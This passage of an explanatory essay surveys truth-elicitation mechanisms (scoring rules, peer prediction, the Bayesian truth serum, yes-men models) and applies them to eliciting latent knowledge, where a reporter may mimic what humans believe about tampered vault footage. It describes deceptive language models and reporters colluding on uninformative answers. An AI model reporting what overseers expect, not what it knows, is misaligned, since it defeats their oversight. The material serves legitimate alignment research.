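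If people occasionally notice the picture, the score can still be corrected, but the result is noisy and sensitive to small mistakes in the error rates. Suppose e₀ falls to 0.91 and e₁ stays at 0.05, so the divisor, 1 − e₀ − e₁, is 0.04. Liu and colleagues show that the variance of the corrected score grows with 1/(1 − e₀ − e₁)², which is 625 here, so the designer needs a very large number of cases to average out the noise. She also needs almost exact error rates. If she believes that e₀ is 0.89 when it is 0.91, an expert whose actual belief is 0.02 maximizes their expected score by reporting about 0.35.

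In practice, tampering would occur on only some nights. Suppose the designer measures both error rates on ordinary nights, when she can find out what happened, gets 0.02 for each, and then applies the correction every night. On a night with hidden tampering, the expert still expects a "yes" verdict with probability 0.95, so the expert's best report is (0.95 − 0.02)/0.96, or about 0.97, compared with 0.95 without the correction. The correction moves the report slightly further from the expert's belief of 0.02 because it treats the verdict as more reliable than it is.

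Averaging the error rates over all nights doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose one theft in ten is hidden, so that e₀ averages 0.113, while e₁ stays at 0.02. The expert's best report on a night with a hidden theft is still about 0.97. On an ordinary night when she thinks the diamond is as likely to be there as not, her best report is about 0.45 instead of 0.5. The average fails because the expert can tell the two kinds of night apart. Even when she is sure the diamond has gone, she has further information about whether the human will be fooled, which breaks the independence condition.

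The designer could use separate error rates for each kind of night if she could sort the nights herself. But she would need to detect the tampering to sort them, and the correction would still be undefined for the nights she classified as tampered.

Liu and colleagues also have a way to estimate the error rates without ever seeing the truth. They turn each forecast into a random yes-or-no answer, so that a forecast of 0.7 becomes "yes" with probability 0.7. Then they count how often one person's answer is "yes", how often two people's answers to the same question are both "yes", and how often three people's are. If p is now the share of all the events that happen, these frequencies should be:

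One "yes": p(1 − e₁) + (1 − p)e₀

Two: p(1 − e₁)² + (1 − p)e₀²

Three: p(1 − e₁)³ + (1 − p)e₀³

The designer can solve the three equations for the three unknowns if she also knows whether more than half of the events happen. Without this fact, she could not tell honest answers from answers in which everyone had swapped "yes" and "no". Liu and colleagues tested the method on 14 sets of real human forecasts. The scores they calculated from the reports alone came close to those they calculated with the true answers.

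The method assumes that people's errors are independent once the truth is given, and that error rates are the same for every question. Labellers who all watch the same screen would break the first assumption. Suppose the diamond is safe on 80 per cent of nights, stolen openly on 10 per cent, and stolen behind a faked picture on 10 per cent. Each labeller misreads the screen 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The equations then give p as 0.9 and both error rates as 0.01. These values are correct for whether the screen shows a diamond, but for whether the diamond is there, p is 0.8 and e₀ is 0.5, because labellers miss nearly all of the hidden thefts, which are half of all thefts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that if people share side information that lets them coordinate their reports, no mechanism can elicit truthful forecasts without the ground truth.

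### How people respond to scoring rules

Even when the designer has the true outcome, people don't always report what they believe. Under the quadratic rule, a risk-averse person may move her report towards 0.5 to make the payment less variable. Experimenters have therefore adopted the binarized scoring rule, which pays in chances of winning a fixed prize. A person who reports q wins with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it doesn't. Her overall chance of winning is 1 minus her expected quadratic loss, so anyone who wants the greatest chance of the prize does best by reporting her true belief, whatever her attitude to risk.

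Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people respond to this rule as the theory predicts. They told University of Pittsburgh students the probability that a computer would select a red urn instead of a blue one, then asked them for that probability, so an honest answer only required repeating a number on the screen. Each student did this ten times, with an $8 prize at stake, and also made harder guesses after seeing balls drawn from the urn. Each version of the experiment had about 60 students. The instructions always said that accurate reports gave the best chance of winning, but the versions differed in what else students learned about the payments.

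| What the students learned about the payments | Reports that differed from the stated probability |
|---|---|
| The chances of winning for every possible report | 41.5% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance of winning | 32.5% |
| A description of the payment procedure, without numbers | 24.5% |
| Only that accurate reports gave the best chance | 21.7% |

The two groups that saw the chances of winning made more false reports than the two groups that didn't. The calculator group made fewer false reports than the group with the numbers alone, though the difference could be due to chance. In another version, students started without the numbers but saw after each round what chance of winning they had earned. False reports rose from 21.7 per cent in the first two rounds to 34.2 per cent in the last two.

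Among students who saw all the numbers, 52.8 per cent of reports were false when the stated probability was 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 or 0.8, compared with 24.6 per cent when it was 0.5. More than half of the false reports about probabilities other than 0.5 lay between the stated number and 0.5. One reason may be that a slightly false report barely lowers the chance of winning. With a stated probability of 0.8, an honest report gives an 84 per cent chance of winning, and a report of 0.7 gives an 83 per cent chance. The false report also raises the chance of winning from 36 to 51 per cent if the urn turns out to be blue, which may appeal to someone who wants some protection against being wrong. Several students explained afterwards that a report of 50 per cent gave them a 75 per cent chance of the prize whichever urn came up.

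Danz and colleagues attribute roughly 38 per cent of the false reports about uneven probabilities to the task itself, for instance to confusion about what to do. They attribute roughly 25 per cent to difficulty in combining the two chances of winning, and the other 37 per cent to something else about the incentives. Risk aversion does not seem to be the explanation, since it did not predict which students made false reports. When they removed any mention of beliefs and offered another group the same pairs of chances, most people again failed to choose the pair with the best overall chance.

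These distortions can change a study's conclusion. Danz and colleagues repeated an experiment on gender and competition in which participants estimated their chance of coming first in a group of four. When participants had no numerical information about the payments, men's estimates were 15 percentage points higher than those of women who had performed equally well. When they had that information, the gap was 4 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

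Later work has not settled how general the problem is. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, confirmed the pull towards the centre by reanalysing the original data, which cannot show whether new participants would behave the same way. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, registered a test with new participants but ended with 8 of the planned 140. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, review a wider set of experiments and conclude that the most popular methods of belief elicitation discourage truthful reports.

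Healy and Kagel got more favourable results. They had people report beliefs in teams of two and read the teams' chat messages for signs of deliberate misreporting. On easy questions, they found very few false reports, even when the teams knew the incentives, and little sign of manipulation in the chat. On hard questions, people were mostly confused or mistaken. When Healy and Kagel repeated the experiment by Danz and colleagues, the results depended on how the screen was designed. In a summary of the same study, Healy adds that people often do not form a precise belief, in which case the rule has no exact number to elicit. Most people told the truth even under a payment scheme that did not reward it. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* summarises an online comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, which similarly found that methods with better theoretical properties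 did not always produce better data than simply asking.

None of these human difficulties carries over directly to a trained function. A reporter doesn't read a table of payments, misunderstand a lottery or protect itself against an unlucky result. For the quadratic loss, the expected slope is 2(q − p), so gradient descent moves q towards p from either side, with no pull towards 0.5. Progress may slow near p, where the slope is shallow, but training still responds to gains that a student would ignore. Too little data or too small a model can still leave a reporter's probabilities wrong.

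The reporter can still learn human biases from its labels. If the designer asked labellers for probabilities and paid them by the binarized rule, a reporter that fitted their answers well would also learn any habit they had of shading those answers towards 50 per cent. A better payment scheme might remove that habit, but it would not correct a labeller who honestly believes that the diamond on the screen is real.

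## Can comparing reports with one another replace the true answer?

Under peer prediction, a rater does best by honestly forecasting another person's report. The designer must choose payments that make a good forecast also reveal what the rater herself has seen.

Rewarding people simply for giving the same answer doesn't get them to report all they know. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, describes a game in which two strangers label the same picture and score when their labels match. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should write "lynx", because her partner probably can't identify the species. The designer therefore doesn't learn which species she recognised.

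### Turning a report into a forecast

Miller and colleagues ask each rater only for her signal and calculate the forecast on her behalf. Suppose that a hotel is equally likely to be good or bad, and that each guest's stay matches the hotel's quality 80 per cent of the time, independently of other guests' stays. Call a good stay a "high" signal and a bad one a "low" signal. A guest with a high signal believes that the hotel is good with probability 0.8. She should therefore expect another guest to have a high signal with probability:

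0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

If she reports "high", the centre enters a forecast of 0.68 that the other guest will report "high". If she reports "low", it enters 0.32. It then scores the forecast by the logarithmic rule against what the other guest actually reports. If the other guest is honest, a guest with a high signal expects to earn:

Honest report: 0.68 ln 0.68 + 0.32 ln 0.32 ≈ −0.63

False report: 0.68 ln 0.32 + 0.32 ln 0.68 ≈ −0.90

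The calculation is the same for a guest with a low signal, so honesty is an equilibrium. The centre could add a constant to make the payments positive without changing anyone's best choice.

Now suppose that every guest says "high" whatever her stay was like. The centre always forecasts a 0.68 chance that another guest will say "high", and the other guest always does, so each guest earns ln 0.68, or about −0.39. A guest who said "low" while the others said "high" would earn ln 0.32, or about −1.14, so no guest gains by changing her report alone. This is an uninformative equilibrium, because the reports reveal nothing about anyone's stay, and guests earn more in it than they would if everyone reported honestly.

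Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) explain in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* why peer prediction always has equilibria in which raters' reports don't depend on what they saw. If all the other raters ignore what they saw, a rater gains nothing by basing her report on what she saw. A designer can at most make these equilibria pay less than honest reporting.

### The Bayesian truth serum

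In the hotel example, guests who always say "high" profit from the centre's mistaken assumption that they are honest. The centre keeps forecasting 0.68 when it should forecast 1. The Bayesian truth serum avoids this by asking people to predict what others will report. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) proposed giving high scores to answers that are more common than people collectively predicted.

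Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each possible answer. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, write the payment to person i, whom the mechanism pairs at random with person j, as follows:

Information score = ln[f(aᵢ) / pⱼ(aᵢ)]

Prediction score = ln[pᵢ(aⱼ) / f(aⱼ)]

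Payment = prediction score + α × information score, where α is greater than 1

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the two people's answers, f is the share of people who gave a particular answer, and pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares that i and j predicted for it. The prediction score is a logarithmic scoring rule, so it rewards an honest prediction. The information score rewards answers that are more common than predicted. If everyone predicts that 10 per cent of guests will call the hotel bad and 20 per cent do, "bad" has an information score of ln 2, or 0.69. "Good" has a score of ln(0.8/0.9), or −0.12, although four times as many guests chose it.

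A guest who had a bad stay has evidence that bad stays are common. Other guests lack this evidence, so she expects them to underestimate how many people will answer "bad". She should expect this even if she thinks most guests enjoyed their stay. In the earlier example, with very many honest guests, someone with a high signal expects an information score of 0.13 for "high" and −0.43 for "low". If everyone says "high" and predicts that everyone will, both scores are ln 1, which is zero.

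The truth serum could help the owner of the SmartVault if some of the people she asks notice the tampering and report it. Suppose that 20 per cent of them answer "gone" and predict that 20 per cent will say so, while the rest answer "safe" and predict that only 1 per cent will say "gone". The average information score is then about 2.40 for "gone" and −0.17 for "safe". "Gone" scores higher because it is much more common than most people predicted. If every respondent were a human simulator, "gone" would be rare on a night with hidden tampering, and no more common than predicted.

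### Making empty agreement worthless

With several questions, a designer can measure how often two people agree by chance and subtract it. Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a payment of this kind in 2013 for questions with two possible answers. In its simplest version, the designer compares two raters' answers to a question that both have answered. She also compares one rater's answer to a second question with the other rater's answer to a third. The payment is:

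(1 if the answers to the shared question match, otherwise 0) − (1 if the answers to the two different questions match, otherwise 0)

When guests in the hotel example are honest, their answers match 68 per cent of the time for the same hotel and 50 per cent of the time for different hotels. The average payment is the difference, 0.18. If everyone always says "high", answers always match in both cases, so the payment is zero. The payment also averages zero if everyone tosses a coin. Shnayder and colleagues extended the method in 2016 to questions with more than two answers. According to Gao and colleagues, the extended version subtracts the agreement expected from how often each rater uses each answer.

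Kong and Schoenebeck show that this payment, the original peer prediction and the truth serum all draw on the same idea, which is to pay people for the mutual information between their reports. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another:

I(X; Y) = sum over all x and y of P(x, y) ln[P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))]

It is zero if X and Y are independent. For two honest guests at the same hotel, the two combinations of matching signals have probability 0.34 each and the two combinations of differing signals have probability 0.16 each. If the signals were independent, all four would have probability 0.25. The mutual information is therefore:

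0.68 ln(0.34/0.25) + 0.32 ln(0.16/0.25) ≈ 0.07

The argument for honesty uses a theorem called the data processing inequality. A rater who exaggerates, adds noise or always gives the same answer is processing her signal before reporting it. If she has no other information about her peer's report, processing her signal cannot increase the mutual information between the two reports. Kong and Schoenebeck conclude that if each rater answers an unlimited number of similar questions, honesty is a best choice whatever the others do, a much stronger guarantee than an equilibrium.

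A rater can still swap "high" and "low" in every report without being paid less, because the swapped reports carry the same information. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that no truthful mechanism can pay strictly more for honest reports than for every such relabelling unless the designer knows something about how the signals are distributed. They regard relabelling as unnatural and risky for people, and it takes as much effort as honest reporting.

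The mechanisms make different demands, which grow weaker in some respects and stronger in others:

| Mechanism | What the designer must know beforehand | What else the guarantee assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Original peer prediction | The raters' shared prior beliefs and how each signal changes them | Different signals lead to different forecasts, and the other raters are honest |
| Bayesian truth serum | Nothing about the prior beliefs | People share the same prior, their signals are independent given the state of the world, and there are infinitely many of them |
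| Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment | Nothing about the prior beliefs | Raters answer several similar questions with two possible answers, in random order, and each signal is right at least half the time |
| Mutual-information payment | Nothing about the prior beliefs | Raters answer infinitely many similar questions in random order |

All of them also assume that each rater has a single signal. Kong and Schoenebeck extend their theory to raters who must work to obtain that signal, but they assume that a lazy rater learns nothing related to what the others have seen. In many real tasks, a lazy rater can still see something that everyone else can see.

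### A cheap signal that everyone shares

Gao and colleagues consider students who grade one another's essays. A student has to read an essay carefully to judge its quality, but she can see its length, formatting and number of grammatical mistakes at a glance. Her classmates can see the same features, so the students can all base their grades on them and agree with one another without reading the essays carefully.

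For simplicity, Gao and colleagues suppose that the easy signal takes no effort to observe, is identical for everyone and reveals nothing about quality. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, careful and honest students with the same 80 per cent accuracy as the hotel guests would earn 0.18 per essay. If half of the essays look tidy and half untidy, students who grade on tidiness alone always agree about the same essay and agree half the time about different essays, so they earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 per essay. The subtraction eliminates the reward for always saying "high", but not the reward for grading on tidiness, because those grades vary from essay to essay.

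Gao and colleagues prove two results about mechanisms that work for any group of at least three people and require no knowledge of how the signals are distributed. They call an equilibrium Pareto dominant if it pays every person at least as much as any other equilibrium does.

- For any such mechanism, there is a situation with more than one signal in which honest reporting of the wanted signal is not Pareto dominant.
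- If the wanted signal takes effort and another signal is free, there is a situation in which everyone would be better off in an equilibrium where they all report the free signal.

To prove the result that ignores effort, Gao and colleagues take two kinds of signal that the mechanism can elicit, one of which pays better, and suppose that the designer wants the other. The mechanism uses only the reports, so its payments can't depend on which signal the designer wants. For the result that includes effort, the two signals can have exactly the same statistical pattern. Reports of either then earn the same payment, so the effort of obtaining the wanted signal leaves everyone worse off if they report it honestly. Neither result means that honesty leaves people worse off in every situation, because that depends on which signals they have.

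The designer can recover the wanted signal by checking some reports against a trusted source, such as a teaching assistant's grade. Gao and colleagues compare two ways of paying for the unchecked reports. One uses peer prediction, and the other pays everyone the same fixed amount. With a fixed amount, the smallest probability of a check that makes careful honesty a best choice is:

p = c / (H − L)

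Here c is the cost of careful work, H is the expected reward for an honest report based on that work when the report is checked, and L is the best expected reward for a checked report without that work. Suppose that reading an essay costs 0.018, the teaching assistant's grades are also right 80 per cent of the time, and the reward for a checked report follows the same formula as before. Then H is 0.18 and L is zero, so checking 10 per cent of the reports is enough.

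Peer prediction for the unchecked reports would make matters worse. Students who all used the low-effort signal would earn 0.5 on every unchecked essay, while honest students would earn only 0.18 minus the effort of reading. The designer would have to check about 68 per cent of the reports before honesty earned everyone as much as the low-effort signal. A student who reports honestly while her classmates use that signal gives up the reward for agreeing with them, a loss she wouldn't face under fixed pay, where her report is compared only with the teaching assistant's. Gao and colleagues prove that every mechanism of this kind they knew of needs at least as many checks as fixed pay.

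### Whether people behave as the theory predicts

People do find the better-paying dishonest equilibria, at least in simple games. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment by Gao, Mao, Chen and Adams in which online workers repeatedly received one of two signals and chose which to report. The workers could see the payments for every combination of reports. They quickly learned to coordinate on untruthful reports that paid more, while a comparison group on fixed pay reported more honestly. The experiment made coordination unusually easy. It also favoured fixed pay because honesty required no effort, and fixed pay might do worse where people have to work to find the answer.

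Lehmann reviews more than 25 mechanisms and calls the evidence that they make people's reports more accurate "sparse and generally weak". Most of the mechanisms are hard to explain to participants, which makes them hard to test. Many studies of the truth serum therefore told people only that honesty would maximise their payment. In one by Weaver and Prelec, people asked a hypothetical question said they would donate 77 per cent of their earnings, while those also given the truth-serum instructions said 47 per cent. People making real donations gave 44 per cent. The instructions brought answers much closer to real donations, but they might have worked equally well if the truth serum had not been used to score the answers.

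In another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, people received no such assurance and saw only their scores, after each question. They gradually stopped claiming to recognise made-up names. Lehmann regards this as weak evidence for the truth serum itself. Other variants, including reciprocal scoring between groups of forecasters, have produced some promising results, but Lehmann does not yet recommend any of the mechanisms for use in science, policy or business.

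### Two reporters watching the same screen

In ELK, the camera image is a signal that every reporter shares and can read with little effort. Suppose a designer trains two reporters on separate predictors for the SmartVault and rewards them by Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment for their answers to "Is the diamond there?" As before, the diamond is safe on 80 per cent of nights, stolen openly on 10 per cent and stolen behind a faked picture on 10 per cent. Two perfect direct translators always agree about the same night. They would agree about different nights with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68, so they earn 1 − 0.68, or 0.32. Two human simulators also always agree about the same night, but they say "yes" on 90 per cent of nights, so they earn 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²), or 0.18.

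Here the direct translators are paid more, because the diamond's location varies more than the picture on the screen. The human simulators would do better if answering from the predictor's internal state cost at least 0.14 more per question than answering from the screen. The simulators would also do better if each direct translator made independent mistakes on more than 12.5 per cent of nights, because the translators would then disagree too often.

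Neither kind of reporter earns the maximum payment of 0.5. Two reporters could earn it by both reporting any visible detail that divides the nights evenly, such as whether the number of bright pixels in the footage is odd or even. Gao and colleagues make a similar point about using a formula to convert an object's description into an arbitrary but predictable answer. If both reporters used such a rule, they would agree perfectly, but the designer would learn nothing about the diamond.

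These problems arise only if translation takes effort or the reporters are limited in what they can report. Suppose translation takes no effort and each reporter can describe both the screen and the diamond. A report about the screen alone is a processed version of the full report, so by the data processing inequality it can't have more mutual information with the other reporter's answer. If both reporters know everything perfectly, the full reports have mutual information of about 0.64, compared with 0.33 for reports of whether the screen shows a diamond. Adding the diamond's location would never reduce the payment, even if the reporters sometimes disagreed about it. A reporter who can only answer yes or no has to choose between the two signals, and if translation takes effort, the choice matters even when a full report is possible.

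For a trained reporter, the cost might be a penalty for complexity or running time. It is not obvious which reporter this would favour, although the Game of Life example suggests it could be the direct translator. With full reports, the reporters can use any consistent code, so the designer would still have to find the part that describes the diamond. This is the problem of ontology mismatch again.

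She can see the screen too, so she could calculate the payment separately for the nights on which it showed a diamond. Human simulators that always said "yes" on those nights would earn nothing, while direct translators would earn about 0.20, because the diamond is missing on one such night in nine. This would reward information that the footage doesn't contain. But the predictor tracks many other hidden facts. If both reporters could tell whether a certain wire in the vault carried a current, and it did on half the nights, they would earn 0.5 by answering "yes" whenever it did.

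Labelled cases could rule out a code about wires, since it would give wrong answers on nights that people can judge, but they could not rule out the human simulator. On the nights that people can label correctly, its answer tracks the diamond perfectly. Gao and colleagues observe that if an easily obtained signal tracks quality perfectly, no number of spot checks will persuade anyone to obtain one that takes more effort. In their formula, H and L are then equal and the designer has to divide by zero. A designer could try combining labels on easy nights with a payment for hidden information on the others. This would penalise a pure human simulator, but a reporter could copy human answers on easy nights and report the wire on the rest.

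### Peer prediction between language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models, using a mechanism that Schoenebeck and Yu had designed for three people. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, called the expert, predicts one participant's answer before and after seeing a second participant's answer. The expert can be much weaker than the participants. The participant whose answer serves as the clue is the source, and the one whose answer the expert predicts is the target. The source's score is:

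S = sum over targets t and experts j of [ln Pⱼ(Aₜ | Aₛ) − ln Pⱼ(Aₜ)]

Here Aₛ and Aₜ are the answers of the source and the target, and Pⱼ is the probability that expert j gives to the target's exact answer. The source gains ln 2, or about 0.69, if the clue raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.4, and loses the same amount if the clue lowers it from 0.2 to 0.1. When the expert's probabilities are correct, the average score is the mutual information between the two answers.

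To obtain the probabilities, Qiu and colleagues showed the expert three earlier questions with answers from two students, "Alice" and "Bob". They then gave it a new question with Alice's answer and measured how likely it was to produce Bob's. They did not need the expert to assess whether either answer was right.

Qiu and colleagues prove two theorems about this score. In one, all the participants and experts share the same prior beliefs about how answers are related. Honesty is then an equilibrium, and it gives each of them the highest expected payment of any equilibrium. The other theorem allows their prior beliefs to differ, provided that they come from the same population and the differences are bounded. It uses a slightly different score, which averages the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, with probability 1 − δ, if the number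 of participants and the number of experts are both at least:

[16(I₀ + L₀)/ε] × ln[(I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ]

In this formula, ε is the most that anyone could gain by deviating, and |A| is the number of possible answers. I₀ limits how strongly two participants' answers can be related, and L₀ limits how far two sets of prior beliefs can differ. If I₀ + L₀ is 2, ε is 0.1, δ is 0.05 and there are four possible answers, the formula requires about 1,470 participants and as many experts. The experiments used far fewer, so the guarantee does not cover their results.

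The theorems also assume that each participant has one private answer, and they define deception as any rule that turns it into a different answer. In Gao and colleagues' examples, a reporter that knows both where the diamond is and what a person would believe has two possible answers. The human simulator's answer need not be a distortion of the direct translator's, so the theorems don't show that honesty about the diamond earns a higher reward. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover only a participant who deceives alone, not collusion.

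### Recovering accuracy with a weak expert

For their training experiment, Qiu and colleagues assembled 37,079 questions in 85 subject areas, including mathematics, law, medicine and general knowledge. They turned the multiple-choice questions into open ones and used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. The participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. One copy had instructions to deceive. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, which is about 60 times smaller.

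The researchers first trained the larger model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer with the higher peer-prediction score in each pair. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than asking a model to grade the answers directly, even when the grader had 7 billion parameters. The score can therefore provide a useful training signal without an answer key, but three of the four copies that produced the answers were honest.

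Weak experts did surprisingly well in tests of whether the scores could distinguish honest from deceptive participants. The experts had between 135 million and 7 billion parameters, and the participants had between 2 billion and 27 billion. Scores predicted honesty better as the participants became larger relative to the experts, even when they were more than 100 times larger. Direct grading did worse than random guessing when the participants were 5 to 20 times larger than the grader. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a strong expert learns little from the source because it can already predict most answers by itself. A weak expert relies more on the source, so an honest clue helps it more and a misleading one hurts it more.

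The same pattern means that a stronger expert can make the method fail. Qiu and colleagues also measured the correlation between each answer's score and whether the answer was correct. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect positive relationship, and a negative correlation means that wrong answers tended to score higher than correct ones.

| Parameters of the expert or grader | Correlation of peer-prediction score with correctness | Correlation of direct grade with correctness |
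|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues note that correlations between a continuous score and a yes-or-no fact tend to be low even when the score is useful. This explains the small correlations but not the negative ones. When they averaged scores and accuracy within each subject, the overall correlation rose to 0.50. It was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Designers could choose an expert by testing several on questions with known answers, as Qiu and colleagues recommend. For ELK, they would have to trust that the same expert also worked on questions that nobody could check.

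### When most of the participants deceive

Deceptive participants can also outscore honest ones when deception becomes common. With four Llama participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest participants scored higher when one of the four was deceptive, but deceptive participants scored higher when two or three were. This would be expected if the expert was rewarding answers that resembled the others.

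Other experiments gave better results. With an expert of 360 million parameters, honest participants still scored higher than deceptive ones when half were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three of the four were. In all three cases, a participant would have scored higher on average by answering honestly if the others' answers had stayed the same. Qiu and colleagues also tested three honest and three deceptive participants from different model families, and weak experts could still tell the honest participants from the deceptive ones. Similarity to the majority therefore can't explain all of the method's success, though it may explain some of its failures.

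None of these experiments tests reporters that share a model of human belief. Most of the deceptive participants were told to give false but convincing answers. An open question has many convincing wrong answers, so two participants could follow these instructions and still give different ones. Human simulators would give the same wrong answer whenever the footage misled people in the same way, so one simulator's answer would make another's easy to predict.

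The closest experiment uses MisleadLM, a model that learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human feedback. Weak experts again distinguished it from an honest model better than stronger experts did. But the other models were of different kinds, so there was no identical model to repeat MisleadLM's mistakes. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier. A closer test would use several reporters that had learned to predict the same group of people, and questions on which those people were reliably wrong.

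## Did economics already know informants who say what the evaluator expects?

Economists have modeled employees, newspapers and professional forecasters with a reason to report what their audience already believes. These models resemble the human simulator more than peer prediction does, because they include an evaluator with an opinion and an informant who can infer it.

### Yes men

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, studied firms that judge workers by a supervisor's opinion. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* gives a simple version of the model. A boss wants to know a number, X. A worker can investigate and estimate X, and the harder she works, the more accurate her estimate is. The boss has her own, less accurate estimate. If nobody will ever learn more about X, the boss can only encourage effort by paying the worker more when their two estimates are close.

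Suppose X is the number of weeks a project will take. The worker's research, which has an average squared error of 4, points to 20 weeks. The boss's estimate has an average squared error of 16. The worker's penalty is the squared difference between her report and the boss's estimate. If she has no idea what the boss thinks, her best guess of the boss's estimate is also 20, so she reports honestly and expects a penalty of 4 + 16, or 20. Halving her squared error through more research would reduce the expected penalty to 18, so the payment encourages effort, as the boss intended.

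Now suppose a colleague tells her that the boss is thinking of 30 weeks, and that the average squared error of this gossip is 5. The worker can predict the boss's estimate from her research, with a squared error of 20, or from the gossip, with a squared error of 5. The best prediction weights each number by one over its squared error:

(20/20 + 30/5) / (1/20 + 1/5) = 28

Her best estimate of the project's actual length is different. The boss does know something about the project, but the gossip is poor evidence about X, with a squared error of 5 + 16, or 21:

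(20/4 + 30/21) / (1/4 + 1/21) ≈ 21.6

She expects a penalty of 4 if she reports 28 and about 45 if she reports 21.6. Because of the gossip, she should also now spend her time studying the boss rather than the project. Halving the error of the gossip would reduce her penalty by about 1.8, roughly twenty times the reduction of about 0.09 from halving the error of her research.

Prendergast argues that firms may do best to give up incentive contracts to keep workers honest. With a fixed salary, the worker in the example has no reason to say 28, but she has no financial reason to do the research either. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, argue that firms don't face this trade-off, because well-designed contracts, which they call integrity contracts, can get both effort and the truth from workers.

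In this example, the boss could at least avoid penalizing honesty by asking the worker separately for her finding and for what she has heard, calculating the 28 herself, and comparing it with her own estimate. A worker who answered "20 and 30" would earn as much as possible. But she would earn the same by answering "28 and 28" or "24 and 29", because those pairs also give 28. The boss would also need to know how inaccurate her own estimates tend to be.

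An easier remedy is for the boss to keep her opinion secret until the worker has reported. Overcoming Bias objects to the model because bosses with yes men usually make their opinions clear instead. One explanation it offers is that their own bosses will judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. The owner of the SmartVault can't easily keep her opinions secret, because she trains the reporter on human labels, and every label is evidence about how people judge footage.

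### Newspapers and their readers' beliefs

A newspaper's readers have no contract with it, but they can stop buying it if they think it is unreliable. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) models an outlet that wants readers to believe its information is good. Readers judge the outlet partly by whether its reports fit what they already believed. This is reasonable, because an accurate outlet will usually confirm things that are probably true.

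Suppose readers think that a certain claim has an 80 per cent chance of being true. An outlet is equally likely to be excellent, which means always right, or ordinary, which means right 90 per cent of the time. If both kinds report what they find, an excellent outlet has an 80 per cent chance of confirming the claim, and an ordinary one has a 74 per cent chance. Readers should therefore adjust their probability that the outlet is excellent as follows:

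After a confirmation: 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.74) ≈ 0.52

After a denial: 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.26) ≈ 0.43

When an ordinary outlet's reporting indicates that the claim is false, the claim is false with probability 0.69, but the outlet would still look better if it confirmed the claim.

This changes if readers learn the truth. They then know that an outlet that got the story wrong is ordinary, while one that got it right has a 53 per cent chance of being excellent. The ordinary outlet's expected reputation is 0.36 if it denies the claim and 0.16 if it confirms it. With these numbers, the outlet does better by being honest if readers learn the truth about more than roughly 30 per cent of stories. Gentzkow and Shapiro similarly predict less bias when readers receive independent evidence, and they present real-world evidence consistent with this. Marginal Revolution's *Jesse Shapiro on media bias* (2006)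 quotes a summary of another prediction, that bias will be greater in stories whose outcomes take some time to emerge.

Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle* explains that this kind of bias can arise even when readers want only the truth, because they may still reward an outlet for telling them what they expect. The human simulator can likewise arise without anyone rewarding flattery.

Gentzkow and Shapiro find that competition between independently owned news outlets can reduce bias. But in Nyman and Cummins's *Yes Men in Tournaments*, employees compete for rewards based on their relative rank, and this can turn them into yes men whose investment decisions agree too closely with preconceived notions.

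### Experts who want to look well informed

The ordinary outlet becomes honest once readers learn the truth often enough, but some experts remain dishonest even when the evaluator always learns it. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) study an expert who receives a private signal about the state of the world and sends a message to an evaluator. The evaluator later observes the true state and judges the expert's ability from the state and the message. The expert wants this judgement to be as favourable as possible. In the basic model, she doesn't know her own ability.

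In the simplest case, the economy will either grow or shrink, and the signal is also "grow" or "shrink". An expert of ability t, between 0 and 1, receives the correct signal with probability (1 + t)/2. Write T for the average ability the evaluator expects and q for the probability of growth before anyone hears from the expert. Honest reporting is an equilibrium only if:

(1 − T)/2 ≤ q ≤ (1 + T)/2

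If T is 0.4, for example, signals are right 70 per cent of the time on average, and q must lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Suppose q is 0.8 and the expert's signal is "shrink". The probability of growth given her signal is still 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63. She is more likely to look right if she predicts growth, so she predicts it whatever her signal, and the evaluator learns nothing from her.

The same expert would reveal her signal under a strictly proper scoring rule, reporting a 63 per cent chance of growth after a "shrink" signal and 90 per cent after a "grow" signal. The evaluator also observes the true outcome when the expert is motivated by reputation, but a reputation for being right isn't a proper scoring rule. A designer therefore has to observe the outcome and also reward the expert in a way that makes honest reporting her best choice. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that suitable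 monetary payments could restore honesty.

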